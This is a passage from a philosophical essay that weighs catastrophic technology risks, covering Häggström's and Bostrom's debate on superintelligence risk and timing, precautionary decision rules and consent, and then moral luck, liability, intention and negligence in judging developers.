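But this overstates the experiment's benefit, because it assumes nobody would ever find the answer more safely. If humanity has a million years ahead of it and physicists could do the experiment safely in a hundred years, doing it now gains only a century of knowing the answer, or one ten-thousandth of the future. With a steady population, the people of that century would each have to value the answer at about seven hours of life. Some physicists would, but most people probably wouldn't.

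### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) makes the same kind of calculation for the release of a new AI model. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product.

Counting future generations raises the expected toll to 10 billion, based on Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ potential future people on Earth. Some of his other estimates include people who settle other galaxies or live as minds on computers. With those estimates, even a probability of 10⁻³⁰ gives trillions of expected deaths. Häggström thinks crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe, so anyone who took such figures literally could never cross one. His example is Sarajevo in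 1914, where wrong turns and chance meetings led to a world war.

He compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it sensible to bet on God. Ignoring tiny probabilities of vast outcomes also has a drawback. Suppose someone is certain to receive one extra year of healthy life. A stranger offers to swap it for a 99% chance of ten years, then that for a 98% chance of a hundred, and so on, each time making the prize ten times larger and cutting the chance by 1% of its current value. Each swap looks good, but after a thousand of them the person has a 0.004% chance of an unimaginably long life and will almost certainly get nothing. To avoid this, they have to refuse, at some point, a prize ten times larger at almost the same odds.

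Häggström gives the 8,000 deaths very serious weight but won't declare the risk forbidden on that calculation alone. Still, the puzzle about tiny probabilities is a poor reason to ignore a one-in-a-million risk. When a probability is as small as 10⁻³⁰, nobody could have evidence for it, and there is usually an equally good case that the same act would prevent a catastrophe, so the two roughly cancel. But people can have real grounds for an estimate of one in a million, and Kent's proposed limit for colliders was a billion times stricter.

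### Rules that put catastrophe first

Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. Sandberg notes that under this rule, the ordinary benefits of an experiment matter little or not at all. The trade-off over weapons also becomes simple in principle, since people should choose the option with the lower total risk of existential catastrophe.

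The rule is less strict about the experiment than it looks, because knowledge can reduce risk. If the findings have a one-in-a-million chance of leading to something that lowers existential risk by a percentage point, they lower it by an average of 1 in 100 million, which is ten times the risk of the experiment. A physicist could defend almost any project this way, and a critic could answer with an equally speculative story about the findings helping somebody build a weapon.

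The philosopher Stephen Gardiner starts from the maximin rule, which is to choose the option with the best worst case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* shows why nobody should use maximin for everything. If one option is worth either 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another is worth either 15 or 5, maximin favours the option worth 7 or 6. It gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions:

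- The decision-makers can't know how likely the outcomes are, or have only very insecure estimates.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they would be rejecting have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes they fear are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. Extinction is clearly an unacceptable outcome, but the physics experiment may fail his principle's other conditions. If physicists have a reliable upper limit of one in a billion, they know something about the likelihood. People who have worked towards the experiment for decades care a great deal about the answer. A one-in-a-billion disaster may also not be realistic enough. According to Hopster, other writers set a similar threshold, which Henry Shue calls an "anti-paranoia requirement". When a case fails one of the conditions, Gardiner's principle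 doesn't apply, and people need another rule to decide whether to go ahead.

The conditions about likelihood and realism are also hard to meet together. A critic has to know enough about a danger to call it realistic but too little to give it a probability, and a developer can dispute either claim.

*Minimax regret*, another cautious rule, can give the opposite answer to maximin. In an example by Sven Ove Hansson, people could add iron acetate to a lake that may be dying. The chemical might save the lake, but it might be unnecessary or useless, and it would harm animals that drink the water. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5. The worst case is −17 with the chemical and −12 without it, so maximin favours leaving the lake alone. Under minimax regret, people minimise the most they could lose by choosing wrongly. Adding the chemical could turn out 5 worse than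 leaving the lake alone, while leaving it alone could turn out 7 worse than adding the chemical, so this rule favours adding it.

Others doubt that any rule of this kind could be right. *There is no core to precaution* disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about caution, and denies that a single decision rule could capture them. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends Martin Peterson's impossibility proofs, which count against rules that give priority to the worst case, to deep uncertainty and values that can't be compared. Some defenders of such rules had replied that the proofs didn't cover these cases.

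A practical objection from climate ethics is more useful for decisions about technology. In *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) argue that a precautionary principle suits a choice between a possible catastrophe and a fairly cheap way of avoiding it. Rebuilding the world's energy system is not such a choice, because it may carry catastrophic risks of its own. Nor is the weapons trade, because humanity is in danger whether or not people accept it.

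Hans Jonas, a German philosopher who also recommended giving pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones, took a harder line. He held that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence. This would forbid the physics experiment, however interesting the result. The ban is attractive because gamblers should bet only what is theirs, and humanity's existence doesn't belong to the physicists. Taken literally, though, it would also forbid acts with a negligible chance of ending humanity, such as crossing the street. And it can't settle the weapons trade, because refusing the trade leaves humanity exposed to the weapons. It works best as a ban on creating a new, non-negligible danger for the sake of something people could do without.

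### What each person could accept

Following Jonas's idea, we might ask whether the physicists could justify the risk to each person who bears it. *Contractualism*, a view developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, takes this approach. It holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time and do not add them up.

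Each person could object that the experiment gives her a one-in-a-billion chance of dying, which is far less than the risk of even a short drive. Someone with no interest in physics might still ask what she gets in return. She could reasonably reject a principle that let physicists skip a cheap precaution, but it would be harder to reject one that allowed very small risks in general, since she benefits from many of them herself.

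A machine that gave each person an *independent* one-in-a-billion chance of death would probably kill about eight people. The experiment gives each person the same chance, but either everyone dies or nobody does. A contractualist who looks only at each person's chances can't explain why the experiment is worse, because the individual complaints are identical. This view also leaves out the people who would never be born if everyone died, since they have no complaint.

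One could ask people whether they accept a risk instead of working out what they could accept. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. If he needs everyone's permission, each passenger has a veto, which seems right for four people in a taxi.

A universal veto would stop nearly everything, because even if only one in a million of the world's 8 billion people refused, there would be 8,000 refusals. Häggström cites Hansson's argument that anything weaker than a veto doesn't count as informed consent, because some people can't opt out. But a universal veto would have ended the technological progress that made people rich. It also favours leaving things as they are, since a patient who will die without a new technology can't veto the delay.

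Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, from voters who understand the issue and in elections where it is central. This is more workable, but it loses part of what made consent attractive. If 60% of the passengers on a bus vote to jump the bridge, the other 40% still have not agreed to it. A majority vote makes the decision more legitimate, but it does not make the risk acceptable to everyone who bears it, and small children and future people cannot vote.

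### Aaronson's 2% and the problem of repetition

The most serious arguments about these rules now concern superintelligence, which Dvorsky, in the Gizmodo copy of his article, named as a possible case of research "simply not worth the benefits". In *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. In February 2023, while working on safety at OpenAI, he confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

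This case is like Sandberg's physics experiment, but the possible benefit and the risk are both far larger. A 2 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people means 160 million expected deaths. By the formula above, the answers would have to be worth about a year and seven months of life to everyone who ever lives, which is a lot to expect even from the true theory of quantum gravity.

Häggström presents the 2% more broadly, as the extinction risk that Aaronson would tolerate from continued AI development, partly in the hope that AI will save humanity from other dangers. Aaronson discusses that hope in a second post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, where he puts the chance that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction at around 2%. He gives a similar or perhaps higher chance to its playing a central part in *saving* humanity. So 2% is both the risk he would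 accept in return for knowledge and his estimate of the actual risk. Only the estimate belongs in a calculation like the weapons trade. If AI is as likely to save humanity as to destroy it, the existential risks roughly cancel and its other benefits can decide the matter, which is close to his conclusion that research should proceed with extreme caution. He may no longer hold these figures. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a later post about a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would kill everyone, he wrote that they had seen further ahead than he had and that he should at least "update".

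Häggström also warns against applying a limit like 2% to each new AI model separately. A company that accepted it for GPT-5 would presumably accept it for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and its competitors would accept it for their own models. After 35 independent risks of 2%, the chance that humanity is still alive is

0.98³⁵ ≈ 49%

To keep the total risk from 35 models at 2%, each could carry a risk of at most about 0.06%. Humanity's chances might be better than 49% because successive models aren't independent, and a safe release is some evidence that a similar model will be safe too. But newer models are usually more capable, and a good record with weak systems may be little evidence that strong ones are safe. Aaronson's definition avoids the problem because it describes a single bargain for all the answers, so the risk is taken only once.

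Häggström doesn't give his own limit. He says only that the present risk is far above it and that AI developers should have to show that the danger is small before they release a model.

### Growth and longer lives

Aaronson's 2% is an intuition, but others have tried to calculate how much risk the benefits of AI could justify. In a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, a utilitarian planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, and the planner can accept a much larger total risk if the AI also lowers death rates.

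A simpler gamble with invented numbers shows why. In this example, a year of life at today's income is worth 6 units. On one view, every tenfold rise in income adds another 2.3 units. On another, extra income soon becomes almost useless, so a tenfold rise adds 0.9 units, a hundredfold rise adds 0.99, and no increase could add more than 1. If the gamble succeeds, people get the benefit in the left-hand column. If it fails, everyone dies at once. The percentages are the highest risks of extinction worth accepting.

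| Benefit if all goes well | Each tenfold rise adds 2.3 | Extra income adds at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the income | 28% | 13% |
| A hundred times the income | 43% | 14% |
| Ten times the income and twice as many years to live | 64% | 57% |

If extra money quickly becomes less valuable as people get richer, becoming a hundred times richer justifies hardly more risk than becoming ten times richer. But twice as many years of life are worth twice as much whether or not the value of extra money falls quickly, so longer lives can justify risks that greater wealth can't.

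In Bostrom's own paper, the main benefit is longer lives. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for someone who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. Disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill 170,000 people a day, and he thinks a well-behaved superintelligence could cure nearly all diseases and reverse ageing. He considers only the interests of people who already exist and leaves the effects on future generations for later work.

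In his simplest model, people either build superintelligence immediately or never build it. The inputs are:

- *40 years* for average remaining life without it. World life expectancy at birth is about 73, the median age is a little over 30, and he rounds the difference.
- *1,400 years* for average remaining life if it succeeds. This is how long people would live on average if they always had the yearly death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07%.

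If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%. If there were a 10% chance that success brought 1,400 years and a 90% chance that it changed nothing, the break-even risk would be 77%. Bostrom also tries versions in which people value later years less than earlier ones or are reluctant to gamble with the years they have. These generally make waiting more attractive, though valuing later years less can make it less attractive if life after superintelligence would be much better.

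He then adds the option of waiting while researchers make the technology safer. People die during each year of delay, so the wait should last only as long as the fall in risk outweighs those deaths. The table applies his formula to three rates of progress, with the risk starting at 50%.

| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of what remains | Risk at which to build | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
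| 10% | 19% | About 9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | About 4 years |

Waiting makes little sense if the risk hardly falls, and a short wait is enough if it falls fast. The longest waits make sense when the risk falls at a moderate rate.

One simplification makes delay look worse than it is. To get an average of 40 more years, Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean 200 million deaths in the first year. At 170,000 a day, the real number is about 62 million, because most people are still far from old age. Putting that rate into the same formula lowers the risk at which to build from 19% to about 6% in the middle row, and so lengthens the wait. (The death rate would rise as the people now alive grew older, so 6% is somewhat too low.)

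In a more detailed version of the model, safety work goes fastest just after researchers get a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. In many of these cases, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But he also writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Nobody controls the timing, and a badly designed pause could push the work into secret or military projects, or lead to a permanent ban or a totalitarian system of enforcement.

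### Where Häggström and Bostrom part

Häggström replies in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom is arguing for a reckless race, which Häggström finds abhorrent. He doesn't accept the disclaimer because he thinks it lets Bostrom put forward a dangerous conclusion and then, if anyone objects, say he was only working out where an assumption leads. He worries about what policymakers and company leaders will do with the paper. The worry is reasonable, since 97% is easier to remember than the assumptions behind it, but it isn't an objection to the calculation. His other complaints are about the premises.

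He finds it striking that Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to draw attention to future generations, leaves them out. With 10¹⁶ future people, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 100 trillion expected lives, while a year's delay loses 62 million. It would therefore be worth waiting more than a million years for that one point, provided that nothing else destroyed humanity first. More realistically, other dangers might carry a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. In that case, if the risk from superintelligence starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting about 38 years gives humanity the best chance of survival, compared with nine years in Bostrom's model.

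In his 2025 paper, however, Häggström called arguments from future people "an impractical detour", because the danger to people now alive seemed reason enough to stop. Bostrom's model makes that position harder to defend. If a successful superintelligence would let people live for centuries, the interests of people now alive can favour taking a large risk. A critic who accepts that benefit needs either an argument from future people or an objection that doesn't depend on adding up years of life.

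Häggström objects on grounds of consent, which he says Bostrom never mentions. He now asks for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. The surgery comparison supports him more than it supports Bostrom, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission, and building superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who never sought its benefits. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests differ, since the old and the sick have less to lose and less time to wait than the young and healthy. These differences are a reason to ask people for their consent rather than decide for them based on an average.

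Häggström also suspects that most people wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, and people might answer differently if they or their parents were dying. But if he is right about what they want, it would be paternalistic to risk their lives because a formula shows they would gain.

They also make different assumptions about what happens without the technology. The passengers in Häggström's taxi can decline the jump and get home five minutes late, while Bostrom's patient is already dying. About as many people die of all causes every 68 minutes as the 8,000 expected deaths in Häggström's example, so if superintelligence would end nearly all death, having it a day sooner would more than justify a one-in-a-million risk. This premise also reverses the verdict of one of the cautious rules, minimax regret. By Bostrom's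 figures, people who build a deadly superintelligence lose 40 years each, while people who refuse a safe one lose the chance of 1,360 more. Minimax regret therefore favours building, whatever the probabilities, while maximin favours refusing if refusal guarantees the 40 years.

Superintelligence may not be the only way to defeat ageing, which weakens the premise. Bostrom accepts that if medicine or more limited AI could do it, most people would live long enough to wait for a safer system. For example, he says a 50-year delay might make sense if we were confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years.

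Häggström and Bostrom disagree less about waiting than the tone of the reply suggests. Häggström wants the companies to stop, and governments to make them stop if they refuse. Bostrom thinks a short pause late in development would do the most good, and he expects many other kinds of pause to go wrong. But in his model the 97% applies only when the alternative is never building superintelligence. If the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, people can expect 40 more years of life if nobody ever builds it, 700 if somebody builds it now and about 910 if everyone waits nine years. A developer who could wait therefore can't count the whole 1,400 years as a benefit of building now, because people would have a better chance of getting them later.

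## Judging developers by foresight, outcome or intention

Developers have to weigh risks and benefits before they know which will occur. In *Objectively evil technology*, Sandberg judges developers by what they could have foreseen at the time with careful thought, and excuses them for harm that nobody could have predicted. Many people instead judge by the outcome or by what the developer intended.

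Suppose two laboratories, one northern and one southern, each spend a year improving a vaccine. They keep the same dangerous virus and use the same equipment, and each runs a 1% risk of a leak that would kill 300 people. Because a good vaccine already exists, each project will save only about one life. The virus escapes from the northern laboratory and kills 300 people, while the southern laboratory has no accident.

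| Standard | Northern laboratory | Southern laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Wrong: three expected deaths for one life saved | Wrong, for the same reason |
| Outcome | Wrong: 300 deaths for one life saved | Not wrong: one life saved and nobody killed |
| Intention | Not wrong: the staff meant to save lives | Not wrong, for the same reason |

If each project could be expected to save 50 lives, someone judging by foresight would clear both laboratories, but someone judging by outcome would still condemn the northern one.

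### Wrong on the facts and wrong on the evidence

An act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense if it is wrong given all the facts, including those nobody could have known, and wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense if it is wrong given the evidence available at the time. Peter Graham's *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* describes an act that is wrong only in the fact-relative sense. Chen flips a light switch to help Gomez look for her wallet. All of Chen's evidence indicates that the switch will only turn on the light, but it sets off a hidden bomb that kills twenty innocent people.

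Judged by the evidence she had, Chen did nothing wrong. Graham argues that the facts determine whether an act is wrong, so he would call hers wrong but blameless, like taking a stranger's coat because it looks exactly like your own. He adds that Chen would deserve blame for *refusing* to flip the switch, since as far as she knew she would be denying Gomez some easy help. Both sides can therefore agree about how to treat Chen, and her case doesn't show which is right.

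A case by the philosopher Frank Jackson puts more pressure on those who judge by the facts. He published it in 1991, and its structure goes back to Donald Regan's work of 1980. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint, and she can give him one of three drugs or none. Holly Smith (2011), in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, reproduces the version by Michael Zimmerman, a philosopher who assigned these values to the outcomes:

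| Treatment | What Jill's evidence indicates | Expected value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50% chance of a complete cure (50), 50% chance of death (−100) | −25 | 50 |
| Drug B | A partial cure (40) | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | The same as for drug A | −25 | −100 |
| No drug | The complaint becomes permanent (0) | 0 | 0 |

Drug A would cure the patient, so on the facts Jill ought to give it. But she can't tell A from C, and a good doctor would give B. Jill knows B isn't the best treatment, because one of A and C would cure him completely. If the facts decide what is wrong, then she knows that giving B is wrong, even though she should give it.

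Zimmerman thinks this refutes the fact-relative view. He argues that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. A conscientious Jill would give drug B, so giving it can't be wrong. On his own view, people ought to choose whatever has the best prospects given their evidence, which isn't always the safest option. With these values, Jill should try drug A if, given her evidence, its chance of killing the patient were below 1 in 15.

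Zimmerman argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that it doesn't help Jill to be told that she ought to give A in one sense of "ought" and B in another. She has to give her patient something, and she wants to know which "ought" to act on. He also distinguishes the evidence from what a person believes, since Jill might have misread it. If only belief mattered, a developer who had convinced himself that his reactor was safe would do nothing wrong by switching it on, however strong the evidence that it was unsafe.

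Those who judge by the facts can give a good reply to the drug case by pointing out that wrongs come in degrees. *Moral Conscientiousness and the Subjectivism/Objectivism Debate about Moral Wrongness*, a chapter by Graham, describes conscientious people as more anxious to avoid grave wrongs than slight ones. On that account, Jill knowingly does something slightly wrong by choosing drug B, which falls 10 points short of the best treatment, to avoid the risk of doing something terrible. Drugs A and C each have an even chance of falling 150 points short, for an average shortfall of 75.

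This reply and Zimmerman's view recommend the same drug. They also agree in other cases, as long as people measure how wrong an act is by how far it falls short of the best one and try to minimize the expected shortfall. The two views then differ only over whether to call Jill's choice "wrong", and most people would find it strange for her to think of it as wrong while she hands over a harmless drug.

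Smith raises a different difficulty with the case of a doctor, Harry, who can leave a patient's tremor alone or choose one of two treatments. At worst, the patient would lose the use of a foot if he does nothing, but could lose the use of a hand, which is much worse, if he gives either treatment. Harry has no idea how likely these outcomes are. A reliable colleague tells him that doing nothing doesn't have the highest expected value, but not which treatment does. Smith thinks a conscientious Harry would still do nothing. He would then be knowingly choosing what is wrong on Zimmerman's view, so Smith concludes that Zimmerman's argument against the fact-relative view would defeat his own view as well. She doesn't conclude that everyone should simply avoid the worst case.

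Zimmerman responded by counting only the evidence that people have actually used to form justified beliefs, according to *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, a review of his 2014 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The change deals with Harry's case, but the reviewer finds that it has strange results elsewhere. For example, someone who borrows a book and forgets all about it might no longer have a duty to return it.

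The results would be worse for dangerous technologies, because a company that left a safety report unread could have a lighter duty than a company that read it. Zimmerman can answer that the company ought to have read the report. But the reviewer objects that conscientious people investigate to find out what their duties already are, not to change them. The evidence used to judge developers should therefore include what they could reasonably have found out. Sandberg's demand for careful thought supports the same conclusion.

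In *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell doubts that much is left to argue about. He writes that the objective "ought" identifies the best decision and the subjective "ought" identifies the wisest decision on the evidence. Conscientious people care about what is actually best, and choosing wisely gives them the best prospect of achieving it.

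Both judgements are useful for technology, at different times. Before anyone builds a device, only the available evidence can guide the decision. If the device later turns out to cause cancer, that is a reason to withdraw it and treat the victims, even if its inventor made a sensible choice.

### Moral luck

If we judge by foresight, we must judge the two laboratories alike, but hardly anyone would feel the same about both. Newspapers would name the northern director and print pictures of the dead, while nobody would have heard of the southern director.

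Philosophers call this problem moral luck. The discussion began with papers by Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* notes that Nagel wrote his as a commentary on Williams's. Both discuss a lorry driver who accidentally runs over a child. If he drove faultlessly, he has nothing to reproach himself for, but he will still feel terrible in a way that a bystander wouldn't. Williams named this feeling *agent-regret*.

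Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, then supposes that the driver hadn't had his brakes checked recently, and that this contributed to the child's death. In that case he will blame himself for the death. If no child had run into the road, he would have blamed himself only slightly, for skipping the check. His negligence is the same in both cases, and he had no control over whether a child ran into the road.

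Nagel argues that people can make this judgement before they know the outcome, so the difference isn't just a matter of shock that would fade once they thought calmly. Someone who has left a baby alone in a filling bath knows, while running upstairs, that she has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if it hasn't. The judgement of political decisions can depend on luck in the same way. If the American Revolution had failed and brought worse repression, Nagel writes, its leaders would have had to blame themselves for what they had helped to bring on their compatriots.

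Nagel doesn't recommend judging by outcomes. He thinks such judgements conflict with the equally natural idea that people are answerable only for what they control, and he offers no solution. He suggests that in cases of negligence, culpability seems to match the fault multiplied by the seriousness of the result. Taken literally, this formula would wrongly imply that the southern laboratory had no culpability because nobody died. The laboratory exposed its neighbours to a risk it couldn't justify, and they would have good reason to be angry if they found out.

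The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* gives a better answer by distinguishing being responsible for more things from being more blameworthy. A murderer is responsible for a death and someone who shoots and misses is not, but both may be equally to blame. Similarly, the northern director is responsible for 300 deaths and the southern director for none, but they are equally to blame for running the risk. This distinction doesn't account for everything people feel about the lorry driver. In *The Moral of Moral Luck*, the philosopher Susan Wolf warns that rejecting such judgements would require a radical and perhaps impossible revision of ordinary morality.

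It is also reasonable to suspect the northern laboratory more, because in real life people rarely know exactly how much risk someone took, and an accident is evidence of carelessness. Suppose half of all laboratories are careful, with a 0.1% chance of a leak each year, and half are careless, with a 1% chance. After a leak, the chance that the laboratory was careless rises from 50% to about 91%. This justifies investigating the laboratory, but once an investigation has established how careful it was, the leak is no reason to blame it more.

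Judging developers by outcome is least useful for existential risks, because nobody would be left to judge a project that ended humanity. If a hundred projects each carry an independent 1% chance of doing so, there is a 37% chance that all of them end safely, and judging by outcome would then clear every developer.

### Wrongness, blame and compensation

Someone who says that the northern laboratory "should be held responsible" might mean that it acted wrongly, that people should blame it, or that it should pay compensation. Each of these claims can be true without the others.

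| Case | Was it wrong to go ahead? | Does anyone deserve blame? | Does anyone owe compensation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Southern laboratory | Yes | Yes, as much | No, since nobody was hurt |
| An engineer builds a nerve gas plant because a dictator threatens her children | Yes | Little or none for her | The dictator does |
| A careful company sells a drug with a side effect that nobody could have foreseen | Not on the evidence | No | Quite possibly the company |

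The drug company matters most for Sandberg's position. Even if developing an unpredictably bad technology isn't immoral, the developer may still have to compensate the victims, because an obligation to pay needn't depend on fault. Lawyers call liability without fault "strict liability". In *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case that the House of Lords decided in 1868, a mill owner's new reservoir burst into old mine workings and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had hired competent people to build the reservoir and had not been negligent himself, but he still had to pay.

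Nagel thinks strict liability may have its uses in law but seems irrational as a moral position. He has a point about holding a person morally accountable for bad luck, but making a company pay is different. The company chose to sell the drug and kept the profits, so it is fairer for it to cover the unexpected costs than to leave them to a few unlucky patients.

The prospect of paying compensation also encourages care, but only up to the amount a developer can afford. Suppose, with invented figures, that the northern laboratory would owe £2 million for each death, or £600 million in total. A 1% risk of that debt is an expected cost of £6 million. But if the laboratory owns only £50 million, that is the most its owners can lose, so their expected cost is £500,000, a twelfth of the full amount. A developer that caused human extinction would pay nothing, because nobody would be left to claim.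 So the greater the possible disaster, the less compensation can replace judging the risk in advance.

### The intention test

Sandberg also considers a version of the disvalue test that replaces "predictably" with "intentionally". He thinks this version is closer to many people's view, since they regard devices for hurting people as inherently evil. But he rejects it because it "lets designers off the hook", and he gives two well-meaning inventors as examples.

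One is "Dr Guillotine", who, he writes, believed his invention would reduce suffering, though it also led to many more deaths. Joseph-Ignace Guillotin, a doctor and member of the French National Assembly, didn't invent the machine. In 1789 he proposed that a simple mechanism should behead everyone condemned to death, whatever their rank. At the time, French executioners usually beheaded nobles, while commoners faced hanging or worse. Antoine Louis, secretary of the Academy of Surgery, designed the machine in 1792, and Tobias Schmidt, a harpsichord maker, built it.

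It is hard to know how many deaths the guillotine added. Revolutionary courts passed about 17,000 death sentences during the Terror of 1793–94, and a quick, reliable method surely made it easier to carry them out. But the authorities also shot prisoners in groups at Lyon and drowned them in the Loire at Nantes, so they had other ways to kill prisoners.

Guillotin is also a poor example for Sandberg's purpose, because the word "predictably" exempts him too. Guillotin was trying to make French punishments more humane in 1789, when France still had a king, and could hardly have predicted the Terror. The men who ordered more machines in 1793 are harder to excuse on those grounds.

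Richard Gatling, who patented his rapid-firing gun in 1862, during the American Civil War, is a better example. Sandberg quotes him as wanting to shrink armies, reduce deaths from combat and disease, and show how futile war is, but the wording looks like a later summary. In a letter of 1877, Gatling wrote that if one man with a gun could do the work of a hundred, there would be less need for large armies, and fewer men would be exposed to battle and disease. By then he had been selling the gun for years and had a reason to describe it favorably.

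Even if Gatling was sincere, his plan had an obvious flaw. A general who can replace a hundred men with one may still keep all hundred and give them more guns, especially if the enemy has the same weapon. Gatling could have foreseen this, so his good motive doesn't excuse him under Sandberg's original test.

Gatling's hope of saving lives may not excuse him under the intention test either. A *motive* is what someone ultimately hopes to achieve, while an *intention* also includes the means. Sandberg applies the same reasoning to landmines. He grants that the ideal mine keeps people away, but says that harming is "inherent in the purpose". By that standard, Gatling intended harm, because his gun was supposed to save lives by shooting people very efficiently.

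A stronger objection to the intention test is that it clears people who foresee terrible harm and don't care. The directors of the two laboratories wanted to save lives, and so might a manufacturer who keeps making cheap medicine that saves ten people, knowing that fumes from his factory will kill a thousand. He intends none of the deaths, since the medicine would be just as profitable if everyone survived.

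### Intended and foreseen harm

Many deontologists would keep both ideas. According to the *doctrine of double effect*, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, intended harm, whether a goal or a means, needs a stronger justification than harm that is merely foreseen. The usual example involves two bomber pilots. One attacks a weapons factory, knowing that the bombs will also kill a hundred people living nearby. The other kills a hundred people in their homes to break the enemy's morale. Only the second pilot's plan depends on the deaths. The first pilot's attack would still succeed if everyone living near the factory were away.

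Intention is harder to judge with landmines, but it seems fair to say that a general who lays them intends to harm soldiers who ignore the warning. He could say that he wants enemy soldiers to stay out of the field and that every explosion is a failure of deterrence. He could add that armies sometimes put warning signs around fields with no mines in them. But a real mine deters soldiers only because it will maim those who come anyway, and the general chose real mines over signs alone for that reason.

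A landmine's developer doesn't intend to harm the farmer who steps on the mine twenty years after the war. The doctrine of double effect therefore treats the farmer's injury as a side effect, and a soldier's as intended. But a soldier attacking another country may be a legitimate target, and most of the people mines kill and injure are civilians. A test focused on intention would give the least weight to these civilian casualties, which are the worst harm mines do.

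Defenders of double effect can answer that the doctrine has always required a good enough reason for causing side effects. The political philosopher Michael Walzer added in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that soldiers must try to reduce the danger to civilians, even at some risk to themselves. That would require the general to map and fence his minefields and arrange to clear them. This requirement is sensible, but it depends on what the general can foresee.

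So intention works better as an addition to the disvalue test than as a replacement for the word "predictably". Sandberg wouldn't go that far. He imagines a mine designed to recognise civilians and not explode near them. He thinks it would be better than a mine that kills anybody, even though some people object that a machine without morals should never make life-and-death decisions, because harm matters more than the machine's lack of morals. He expects a test based on human dignity to run into similar trouble. He still keeps both ideas as rules of thumb, since he doesn't want too many clever people working on better ways to harm or degrade others.

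Another reason for a consequentialist to care about intention is that it helps predict harm. If a car injures people more often than its makers expected, they have a reason to make it safer, whereas the makers of a weapon that injures people less often than expected have a reason to make it more harmful. Forge, who condemns all weapons research, treats the purpose of the work as decisive, not just as evidence of likely harm.

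### Recklessness, negligence and culpable ignorance

If developers are answerable for what they could foresee, they need to know how thoroughly they must look for risks. The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), applies the ordinary ideas of recklessness and negligence to scientists. People are *reckless* when they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and *negligent* when they don't know about the risk but ought to. The director of the northern laboratory would be reckless if he had read that a leak was likely to kill more people than the vaccine would save, and negligent if he had never asked about the risk.

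Douglas argues that scientists have the same duty as everyone else to consider the consequences of what they do, although some scientists have thought that their job is to find the truth and leave the consequences to others. If scientists gave up this responsibility, someone else would have to take it over and supervise their work closely, and scientists would lose much of their freedom. Outsiders would also often do it badly, because the people who know the work best are usually the first who could notice a danger.

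She measures negligence by what a reasonable scientist in the field would foresee. This is fair to individuals, since nobody can expect a chemist to know what no chemist has discovered. It works less well when a whole field has bad habits. If no virologist checks the seals, then by the field's standards a reasonable virologist doesn't have to. The standard should therefore be what people in the field would notice if they looked properly, and outsiders may have to help decide what that involves.

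How hard developers should look for hazards depends on how much harm their technology could do, so the maker of a new toaster can reasonably stop looking long before the maker of a new virus. Suppose a £1 million inspection would catch nine out of ten of the faults behind the laboratory's 1% risk. It would prevent an average of 2.7 deaths, at about £370,000 each, which most rich countries would consider good value. If a leak could only give three people a cold, the same inspection would be a waste of money.

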